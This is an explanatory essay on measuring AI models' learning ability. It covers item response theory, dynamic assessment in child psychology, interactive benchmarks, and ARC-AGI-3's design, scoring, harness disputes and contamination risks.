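The absence of a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff doesn't rule out contamination if a language model wrote or reworded the test questions, as is true of many generated questions. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same programs would still solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original wording, but the drop disappeared in the rewritten versions, even though the models' training data was the same.

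### Choosing the next question

An adaptive test chooses questions near the limit of the test-taker's ability, since we learn little from questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many adaptive exams, uses the same formula as Epoch AI's capabilities index, but for single questions instead of whole benchmarks:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

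Here P is the probability of a right answer, θ the test-taker's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its slope.

How much an answer would tell us about θ is the question's information, a² × P × (1 − P). Suppose a model's estimated ability so far is 0.5 and three questions are available:

| Question | Difficulty (b) | Slope (a) | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
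| A | −1.0 | 1.0 | 82% | 0.15 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 46% | 0.56 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.16 |

The program picks B. Question C matches the model's ability exactly, but its slope is so shallow that the answer would provide little information. If the estimate of 0.5 had a standard error of 1, a right answer to B would raise the estimate to about 1.0 and a wrong one would lower it to about 0.05. The program then recalculates the information of the remaining questions and picks the next one. This usually takes far fewer questions than a fixed test of the same precision, which saves money when each answer is expensive to produce.

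Estimating a and b is hard because there are few leading models, and many of them are closely related. An exam board can first try each question on hundreds of people. Stanford AIMS Lab's grid of HLE results, for example, has only about seven answers per question from which to estimate both.

The formula also assumes that a question that is harder for one test-taker is harder for all of them, at least when the slopes are similar. In the grid puzzles, however, moving an object left was harder than moving it down for Claude 3.7 but easier for o1-mini, so no single value of b would fit both models.

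Some newer adaptive tests generate harder questions instead of choosing them from a bank. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a "teacher" model writes a passage containing a flaw, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. An "orchestrator" model checks that the question is clear and fair, and a "student" model tries to answer it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version. The question joins the test once the student fails, or after a set number of rounds.

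The method needs no formula for difficulty, but it also has no independent check on the answers. In each set of questions, models from one family play all three roles. Questions with a wrong answer in the key can survive along with the hard ones, as in HLE's difficulty check. The results give some reason for concern, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54% and GPT-4o 56%, although GPT-4o is much stronger on most tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 20%, against 54% for its predecessor, and the drop looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a loss of reasoning ability.

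### Comparing scores from different questions

If a model scored 60% on a static test last year and another scores 70% this year, both answered the same questions. If the questions change, the difference could come from the models or from the test. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores are comparable within a release. Comparing scores between releases requires an extra step that exam boards call equating.

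The usual way to compare scores from two versions of a test is to include some of the same questions, known as anchor items, in both. Suppose an older model scored 70% on version 1 and a newer one scored 66% on version 2, but on the 100 questions that the versions share, the older model got 60% and the newer one 68%. The newer model is probably better, and the questions that aren't shared are probably harder in version 2 than in version 1. Item response theory can use the anchors to place all the questions from both versions on a single scale of difficulty.

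Anchors have to stay in use from one version to the next, so they are the questions most likely to leak. If the newer model had memorized some of them, its 68% would be too high. The equating would then make version 2 look harder than it is and inflate the adjusted score of every model that took it. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk, but the company that runs a model still receives every question the model is asked.

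Testers can also run the same models on the old and new versions of a test. When White and colleagues did this with LiveBench, the average score fell by about 1.2% over two updates. They took this to mean that the test was getting harder, but the models could equally have seen some of the older questions, in which case the old scores were too high and the new version is no harder. This method also requires the old models to remain available, and developers regularly withdraw them.

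## Tests that measure learning while the test is under way

Even new questions measure what a model can already do, whereas Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns to do what it can't do yet. Psychologists have been trying to measure something similar in children since the 1930s, and their difficulties suggest what can go wrong when testing models.

### Two children with the same score

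The intelligence tests of Vygotsky's day gave credit only for problems a child solved alone. An answer didn't count if the examiner had asked a leading question or a teacher had started the solution. In *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development*, a lecture from the last years of his life, Vygotsky (2011) argued that this leaves out something important. He described two ten-year-olds who could both solve problems typical of an eight-year-old but no harder ones. He then helped them, for example by demonstrating a method or starting a solution for them to continue. With this help, one child solved problems up to the level of a twelve-year-old, but the other only up to the level of a nine-year-old.

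Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. In his example, two children would have received the same score on an ordinary test, but the gap was four years for one and one year for the other.

He also distinguished how much pupils know from how much they learn. An adult who joined a second-grade class would rank first on knowledge tests in every subject but learn nothing all year.

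### Teaching in the middle of a test

Later psychologists developed the idea into various forms of dynamic assessment. In the simplest, test-teach-test, the child is taught between two similar tests. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* describes the usual interpretation, which is that the first score shows the child's present level and the second shows the level the child could reach.

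Another procedure uses graduated hints. Suppose a child has to continue the series 2, 5, 11, 23. If the child is stuck, the examiner works through a fixed list:

1. Look at how each number is related to the one before it.
2. Try doubling.
3. Double the number, then add one.
4. The answer is 47, and here is how to get it.

The child then tries another series. The fewer hints a child needs, the better the score. This method avoids comparing two test scores, but a child who has seen similar series before will also need few hints, so the number of hints reflects both learning and prior knowledge.

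Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist, let the examiner decide what help to give as the session went on. His Learning Potential Assessment Device is the best-known system of this type. The American psychologist Milton Budoff gave every child the same coaching between two tests and was interested in children who scored low at first but gained a lot. The Feuerstein Institute's *LPAD* (2023) lists Budoff's "Learning Potential" among the more systematic alternatives to Feuerstein's approach.

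According to *Fine-Grained Assessment of Children's Text Comprehension Skills*, free interaction can bring out the best a particular child can do, while a fixed script makes the results easier to compare. Ranking models requires a fixed script, because otherwise a model's score could depend on how good its teacher was.

### How well dynamic tests predict

There is modest evidence that dynamic tests predict later achievement. *Concurrent and predictive validity of dynamic assessments of early literacy skills* (2022) combined 30 studies and found a strong relationship between dynamic tests and static tests taken at about the same time. This suggests that the dynamic tests measure relevant skills, but it also limits how much information they can add to static tests.

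In studies of children learning to read, adding dynamic scores to static ones typically explained about another 5% of the variation in later reading. This advantage can fade. In one group of children, a dynamic test taken in kindergarten explained an extra 7% of the variation at the end of that year and 3% early in first grade, but its contribution was no longer statistically significant by the end of first grade. One likely reason dynamic tests help most at the start is that nearly all children who haven't begun to read score close to zero on an ordinary reading test, so it can't distinguish among them.

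Predictions can also fail when the measurement was right. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, give the example of Olivia, who has low test scores but does well with help. If her school keeps teaching her the same way, her potential will probably never show up in her results. They think the main value of dynamic assessment should be in guiding teaching, but found that support for this still came mostly from case studies. Feuerstein's ideas had been very influential, but few schools used his device.

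*When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* reports that research on dynamic tests of cognitive ability has become less common, partly because the teaching in these tests is hard to standardize. The review also finds more evidence that the tests predict outcomes than that using them improves decisions.

### The trouble with gain scores

The obvious score for a test-teach-test procedure, the second test score minus the first, is usually much less reliable than either test score alone.

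Suppose that scores on both tests have a variance of 100, of which 90 comes from real differences between children and 10 from luck. Each test then has a reliability of 0.9, which is very good. Suppose also that the two scores correlate at 0.8, because children who did well before the lesson mostly do well after it. The variance of the gains is

100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40.

Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences, because they were in both scores, but the luck in the two tests doesn't cancel out and contributes 10 + 10 = 20 to the variation in gains. Half of the total variation in gains is therefore noise, and the reliability of the gain score is only 0.5.

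In general, if both tests have the same variance and the same reliability r, and their scores correlate at c, then

reliability of the gain = (r − c) ÷ (1 − c).

If c rises to 0.85, the reliability of the gain falls to 0.33. The reliability would be higher if children differed a lot in how much they learned, because the correlation between the tests would then be lower.

Luck also makes low scorers look like fast learners. A child who was unlucky on the first test will probably do better on the second even if the lesson was useless, and a lucky child will probably do worse. On an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9 and an average of 100, children who score 130 should average about 127 on a retest, and children who score 70 should average about 73. Vygotsky cited studies in which children who started school with a high IQ tended to lose points and those with a low IQ tended to gain them. He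 took this as evidence about the effect of schooling, but luck could explain some of it.

Which learner has made more progress can also depend on the scale used. In one of Vygotsky's examples, some pupils go from reading 20 words a minute to 30 in a year, and others from 5 to 15. Both groups gain ten words a minute, but he credits the slower readers with more progress because they tripled their speed. Similarly, when a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, it gains fewer percentage points than one that rises from 40% to 50%, but it halves its number of errors.

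People improve with practice, whether or not anyone teaches them. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* compared psychiatric patients who had training between the tests with others who only practiced and with a control group. The three groups did not differ significantly. With only 40 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of training, but it shows why a gain after training isn't enough evidence that the training caused it.

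### A learner that starts over each time

A released language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed no matter what a user types. The model can still learn in a limited sense, because each new reply depends on everything in its context, which is the text of the current session. If the context contains an explanation of a new rule, the model may apply the rule correctly. This learning is lost when the session ends unless software has saved notes for the next one.

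Vygotsky favored giving children help partly because he thought it reveals abilities they are still developing. A model with fixed weights isn't developing any, and its successor comes from more training, not from the hints in a test. A hint test therefore provides little evidence of what the model will be able to do alone next year. It does provide some evidence of how well people can use the model now, since they routinely give it instructions, examples and corrections.

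Fixed weights also let a tester repeat a lesson from the same starting point, which psychologists can't do with a child who has already learned it. The tester can start a hundred fresh sessions with the same model, give the lesson in half of them, and give only practice questions in the rest. The difference between the two average scores shows the effect of the lesson, and running more sessions reduces the noise as far as the budget allows.

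It is harder to be sure that the lesson was new. A hint such as "try doubling" may only prompt the model to use something from its training data. To measure learning, the tester needs material that can't have been in that data, such as the facts of an invented story or the rules of an invented game.

### Twenty rounds with a judge

*Interactive Benchmarks*, released in March 2026, uses stories with a missing explanation. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, argue that most tests neglect a central part of intelligence, namely deciding what information to get and how to use it. In their main test, the model plays a situation puzzle. A well-known puzzle of this type has a man asking a bartender for a glass of water. The bartender points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. (He had hiccups, and the fright cured them.)

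The model has 20 rounds, and in each it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose a full explanation. A second model, which has the answer, acts as judge and replies "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant" to a question, and "correct" or "incorrect" to an explanation. A wrong explanation uses up one round.

When six models had to answer the 46 puzzles immediately, without questions, none of them solved any, so they had evidently not memorized the answers. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the puzzles, GPT-5 mini 17% and Qwen3-Max 4%, or only two puzzles. The models were mostly smaller or faster versions of the leading models at the time.

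Yue and colleagues also report how many rounds the models needed, which resembles a count of hints. Kimi K2 averaged the fewest, at 12.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the most, at 18.0. But each average includes only the puzzles that model solved. A model that solves a few easy puzzles and fails the rest will look quick, so these numbers don't show which model learns fastest. Counting every failure as 20 rounds would be fairer.

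Another test measures improvement over a single attempt. The model gets a short, incomplete description of a web page and has to write code that reproduces it. In each of 20 rounds, it submits a version and asks a judge one yes-or-no question about how the version differs from the target. Compared with a single round, Grok 4.1 Fast gained 3.9 points, GPT-5 mini 3.1 and Kimi K2 only 0.2. Part of the gain could come from having 20 chances to revise the code. A run with 20 revisions and no answers from the judge would separate the effect of revising from the effect of the answers.

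In the mathematics test, which uses 52 problems from HLE, the model can check individual steps of its reasoning with the judge. Yue and colleagues compared the results with those from several independent attempts that used about as much text in total, and concluded that independent attempts underestimate the models. That comparison favors the interactive version, because its judge has the reference solution. A reply with four possible values can carry up to two bits of information, so 20 replies could in principle give the model up to 40 bits about a solution that it doesn't get in the independent attempts. The higher score is good evidence that models can use feedback, but not that they are better at mathematics than the independent attempts showed.

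The last two tests are games against other models. One is poker, and in the other, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gets 3. The game may end at random after any round, so neither player knows which round will be the last. A good player has to work out the opponent's habits from earlier rounds, which is a kind of learning. But the score also depends on the opponents, so a model could rise or fall in the ranking because another model joined the tournament.

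All these tests measure how well a model uses information about one puzzle, page or opponent. The model doesn't need anything it learned from one puzzle to solve the next. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, each game has a series of levels, and the later levels depend on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It has 135 games designed by hand. The games come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move. Its replies stay in its context from turn to turn, so it can keep notes on what it has found out.

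The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. After each move, the game shows the new grid, sometimes with a short animation first. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reactions don't help. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the possible actions are:

- four keys that usually stand for up, down, left and right
- a fifth key that might rotate, pick up or fire something, depending on the game
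- a click on any cell
- undo

Each game uses only some of these actions. The player can see which ones are available but not what they do. If clicking is available, the player also has to find out which of the 4,096 cells respond.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) names four abilities its games are meant to test. Exploration is getting information by trying things. Modeling is working out the rules well enough to predict what a move will do. Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for without being told what counts as winning. Planning and execution is finding a route to the goal and changing it when something unexpected happens. A single score covers all four, so a low score doesn't show which ability was missing.

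The designers tried to limit what a player needs to know beforehand. Players need to understand that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. These ideas all come from the Core Knowledge theory that Chollet used earlier. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a meaningless four-character name, such as vc33, so that the name gives no hints about the game.

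The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. A game has at least six levels and should take a person no more than about 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public completed every level on their first try. The successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

### Checks for novelty and luck

If two games had much the same solution, a player who learned one could solve the other without learning much more. The designers therefore considered whether one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, they treated the games as probably too similar.

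This is a loose check. Suppose each game takes 100 lines of code to solve, and 60 of those lines are the same. A joint program needs 140 lines, only 30% fewer than the 200 in the two separate programs, so the games count as distinct although they share more than half of their solutions. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than either of them, so it can be 50% shorter than the pair only if one solution works for both games. The designers also avoided similarities to existing video games, but they relied on judgment to do so.

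The checks against lucky play are stricter. Programs made up to a million random moves in each game and were not supposed to beat any level after the tutorial. The team also mapped each level as a network, with game states as points and actions as lines between them, to estimate how often a random player would win. Random players were allowed to win at most once in 10,000 attempts. The paper's example, the first level of a public game, has odds of 1 in 355, presumably because tutorial levels are allowed to be easy.

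### Public and private games

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are fully private and used for a competition with prize money.

The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, which reverses the design of the earlier versions. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and the private puzzles resembled the public ones. Developers can therefore practice heavily for ARC-AGI-2 by having a model invent similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on millions of them.

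ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colors for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor ARC. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show how much the material raised its score.

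### From actions to a score

A player scores well on ARC-AGI-3 by completing levels in few moves. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)².

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Suppose a game has five levels, as in ARC Prize's own examples, and the human figure is 10 actions on each. A model completes the first four levels in 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions and fails the fifth.

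| Level | Model actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32%. Without the squaring, it would be 6.5 ÷ 15, or 43%. If the score were the share of levels completed, it would be 80%. The final result is the average score across all games.

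One of the two upper limits applies to the score for each level. A model that beats the human figure can score more than 1, but not more than 1.15. The paper's text limits the score to 115%, but its equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and its software changelog for 14 April 2026 both apply the 1.15 limit to the level score itself. A model reaches this limit by using about 7% fewer actions than the human figure, and using even fewer does not raise the score.

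The other limit depends on how many levels the model completes. In the example, the completed levels have a combined weight of 10, so the score can't exceed 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The limit doesn't change the score in this case. But if the model had taken 9 actions on each of the first four levels, each level would have scored 1.15 and the average would have been 77%, which the limit would have reduced to 67%.

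In official runs, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This can lower scores a lot, because the model never plays the remaining levels. The paper argues that the rule hardly affects scores, since such a slow level would earn at most 4% anyway, but this counts only the level on which the model was stopped. Suppose humans need 10 actions on each of five levels, and a model needs 60 to understand the first level but only 10 on each of the others. Under the formula alone it would score 94%, but if the run ends after 50 actions, it scores zero. We would expect some good learners to start slowly and then progress fast, and the rule can't distinguish them from players who never learn.

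ARC-AGI-3 avoids the main problem with gain scores because it has no first test to subtract. Nobody can have any skill at a game they have never seen, so everyone should start from zero, and performance on a first attempt can be used to measure learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* gives this as the reason for counting only first attempts. The argument depends on the games being new to the player. A model that has practiced on thousands of similar games doesn't start from zero, so its score mixes learning with existing skill, as a count of hints does.

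### What the action count leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model that writes a hundred pages of reasoning, or simulates thousands of possible moves, before pressing a key gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* objects that this puts people and machines on different scales.

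The rule doesn't count people's thinking time either, but a person will work on a small puzzle for only about eight minutes, and a model can do an enormous amount of computation in that time. ARC Prize also plots the cost of each run next to its score, so readers can at least see which results were expensive.

The paper calls its decision to measure efficiency only by the number of actions "opinionated". There is a good reason for this decision, because each action gives the player new evidence about the game, and a player who needs less evidence has in some sense learned more efficiently. In terms of Chollet's definition, though, the count covers only the experience gained during the test and leaves out whatever the model learned from its training data, which may include a great many games.

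How much the action count matters also depends on the task. If each laboratory experiment takes a week, a scientist who needs 10 experiments is far better than one who needs 50, but a programmer who runs the code 50 times instead of 10 loses only a few minutes. Models do much of their practical work in settings like the programmer's, where extra attempts take little time, so penalizing those attempts measures something that users may not care about.

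The squaring makes the penalty steeper. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* argues that it penalizes anything below human level while the upper limit hides anything above, so the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches people. This criticism is too strong for models near human level, since one that uses 50% more actions than the human figure still gets 44% for the level. It is fairer for weak models, since one that uses four times as many actions gets 6%, which looks much like failure even though the model solved the level.

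Chollet defended the formula on the forum Hacker News. He said it was meant to discount brute-force attempts and reward progress on the harder levels, and that it follows a standard measure from robot navigation. That measure compares the shortest route with the route the robot took, but it doesn't square the ratio.

### Grid games as a sample of new skills

ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-3 a test of "general agentic intelligence". The games are varied, but they all take place on a small colored grid, with a handful of controls and a definite way to win. People also learn languages, trades, social customs and the habits of a new boss. We have to assume that whoever learns the games quickly would learn these things quickly too if we want to treat the games as a test of general intelligence.

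Research on people gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Vygotsky (2017), in *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, discusses experiments by Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth in which adults practiced judging short lines and were then unable to judge long ones. Elliott and colleagues describe similar recent work, in which training skills such as working memory sometimes improved laboratory results but did little for schoolwork. They also expect dynamic tests of school subjects to predict mainly performance in the subject tested. These findings are a reason to test the assumption, but they don't refute it, because they concern whether practicing one skill improves others, not whether quick learners in one area are quick in others.

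The ARC-AGI-3 paper acknowledges that a developer can raise a model's score by building in strategies for this type of game, without improving the model at anything else. ARC Prize therefore tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, which is sensible. But if such preparation alone can raise the score, the score indicates general ability only in models that haven't had any, and outsiders usually can't check whether a model has.

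Vygotsky would probably have had a different complaint. He criticized the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget for asking five-year-olds questions such as why the sun doesn't fall down. Piaget chose questions no child could have learned to answer, so that the replies would show the child's thinking free of any teaching. Vygotsky thought this missed how children develop, because they always build on something they have learned before. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made a choice like Piaget's when they removed language, symbols and instructions. This makes the comparison between people and models cleaner, but it excludes the most common way adults learn a new job, which is from an explanation or a manual. A language model might learn very well from a manual even if it is poor at discovering the rules of a game without instructions.

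The games are also short. A model can keep everything it has learned about a game in its context, and it never has to remember anything from one game to the next. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether a model can learn over weeks or months, as a new employee does. A model with fixed weights could do that only by using notes or other software to keep what it learned between sessions.

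## Whether an interactive score belongs to the model or to the software around it

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, less than eight months after the games were released, GPT-6.2 achieved the first perfect score. In between, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about what the low scores had measured, because changing the harness, the software around the model, could raise the same model's score by 30 points or more.

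ARC Prize now reports two kinds of run. Its standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features the model's developer supplies. The scores below are for the 55 semi-private games.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
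| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores of the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists only one score per model and doesn't name the harness, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score. Scores rose suddenly. Karten's *Continual Harness* gave 1.5% as the best verified score on 30 June, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July.

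### What the first harness deleted

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to what happened between moves:

1. The model received the new grid, reasoned privately about it, and replied with a move and perhaps a short note.
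2. The harness saved the grid and the reply but deleted the private reasoning.
3. Once the saved history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

The model's input therefore included its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them. If it had produced pages of reasoning to work out that one block mirrors another and then replied only "left", it had to work that out again on the next move.

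Dropping old messages made this worse. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 grids fill the history. People need around 50 moves to finish the sixth level of the game vc33. Before finishing that level, a model would lose everything it had seen on the first five levels and at the start of the sixth.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the history. The other, called compaction, replaces an overlong history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell which mattered more.

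The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is for the semi-private games, on which Sol had done worse. If the two settings had also nearly tripled Sol's 7.8% on those games, it would have scored about 22%, still below Opus 5.

ARC Prize had noticed a related problem a few weeks earlier. Its original prompt mentioned that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, as a hint to write down useful thoughts, but the GPT and Gemini models replied with only the name of a move. In June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation made the instruction explicit. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore come from runs in which the models had almost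 no notes.

Poor memory can't be the whole explanation. The Claude models did write notes, but Opus 4.6 scored only 0.5%. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, less than GPT-5.5.

### Help from people who know the games

ARC Prize kept the harness plain so that every model would get the same prompt and interface, which makes a difference in scores easier to attribute to the models. The foundation also worried that people who know the games could put their own understanding into the harness. To show how far this can go, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, much as Block's lookup table retrieves stored responses.

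A harness from Duke University, a less extreme case, lets the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as clear evidence that handmade harnesses work on games their builders have seen and don't transfer to others.

The example is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to the paper, the researchers built their harnesses around three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and had no access to the rest of the public set. Since tr87 isn't one of these three, the 97.1% looks like successful transfer. bp35 is one of the hardest public games for people, and only 2 of 14 finished it. A general memory aid would produce the same pattern, because it would help the model where forgetting was the main obstacle and do little where the game itself was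 too hard.

Later results suggest that such tools can be quite general. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with an Nvidia harness, Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. Tufa Labs led ARC Prize's competition at the end of June with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. It won in December with 72.56%. But competition entries are built for these games, so ARC Prize has good reason to keep them off the leaderboard it uses to judge general ability.

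### Testing the product as people use it

OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and that customers use them that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures the model in a condition it was never meant for.

Keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next arguably also makes the comparison with people fairer, because ARC Prize's human players remembered their own thoughts. To play under the original conditions, a person would have to forget their reasoning after every move and start again from a list of past moves and whatever they had written down.

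Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. I think he is right to distinguish general settings from benchmark-specific harnesses, because summarizing a long history also helps with writing software or running an office, while a rule about what the colored blocks in tr87 do helps only with that game.

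### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs (the costs below are to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
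|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score. Many reports compare that score with Sol's 7.8%, but the two come from different harnesses, as TNW points out after making the same comparison itself. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

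In the bottom row, reasoning effort is set to "none", so there should be little or no private reasoning for the adapter to keep, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably comes from how the adapter stores the history of the game. In the standard harness, "none" may have beaten "low" because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its visible reply, which that harness carries forward. But ARC Prize runs each condition only once, so luck could account for some of the difference.

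The choice of harness changes which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. Scores in the standard harness depend on how well a model writes notes to itself as well as how well it works out the games, so Fable 5.2 may lead there because it writes better notes. Note-writing is a useful skill, but people who read the leaderboard as a ranking of learning ability won't know that it affects the score.

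Harnesses don't always matter this much. In Ríos-García and colleagues' study of AI scientists, the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance. The games are unusually sensitive to the harness because a clue from the third move may be needed on the sixtieth.

The adapter runs were also cheaper. In the standard harness, some of the lowest-scoring settings cost the most, probably because a model that can't solve a game keeps making moves until it reaches the limit. Even the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human players were paid about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs exceeded that, including the ones that set the record scores.

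### Practice on similar puzzles

Practice is harder to detect than a helpful harness because it happens during training. The best evidence about it comes from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are sets of static grid puzzles.

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through huge numbers of short programs. By 2024, the best entry solved 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains itself on the examples in each puzzle before answering. Scores were lower on ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% with a small model of four billion parameters and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

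Commercial models scored higher than the competition entries and improved faster. According to ARC Prize, in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers reached 54% at $30 per puzzle. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 and nine other models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that 98.5% is the practical ceiling.

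Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's color code fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that Google generated millions of puzzles to train the model. It could have learned the colors from the ARC puzzles, solutions and code that people have posted online since 2019.

Faisal mentions a more telling result, in which a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, though the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. A model that small is far from being a capable general assistant, so skill at the puzzles can evidently exist without much other ability, as Chollet had warned about skill at any single task.

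ARC-AGI-3's games are harder to prepare for because the private ones deliberately differ from the public ones. But a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model to explore them, and ARC Prize would have no sure way of knowing.

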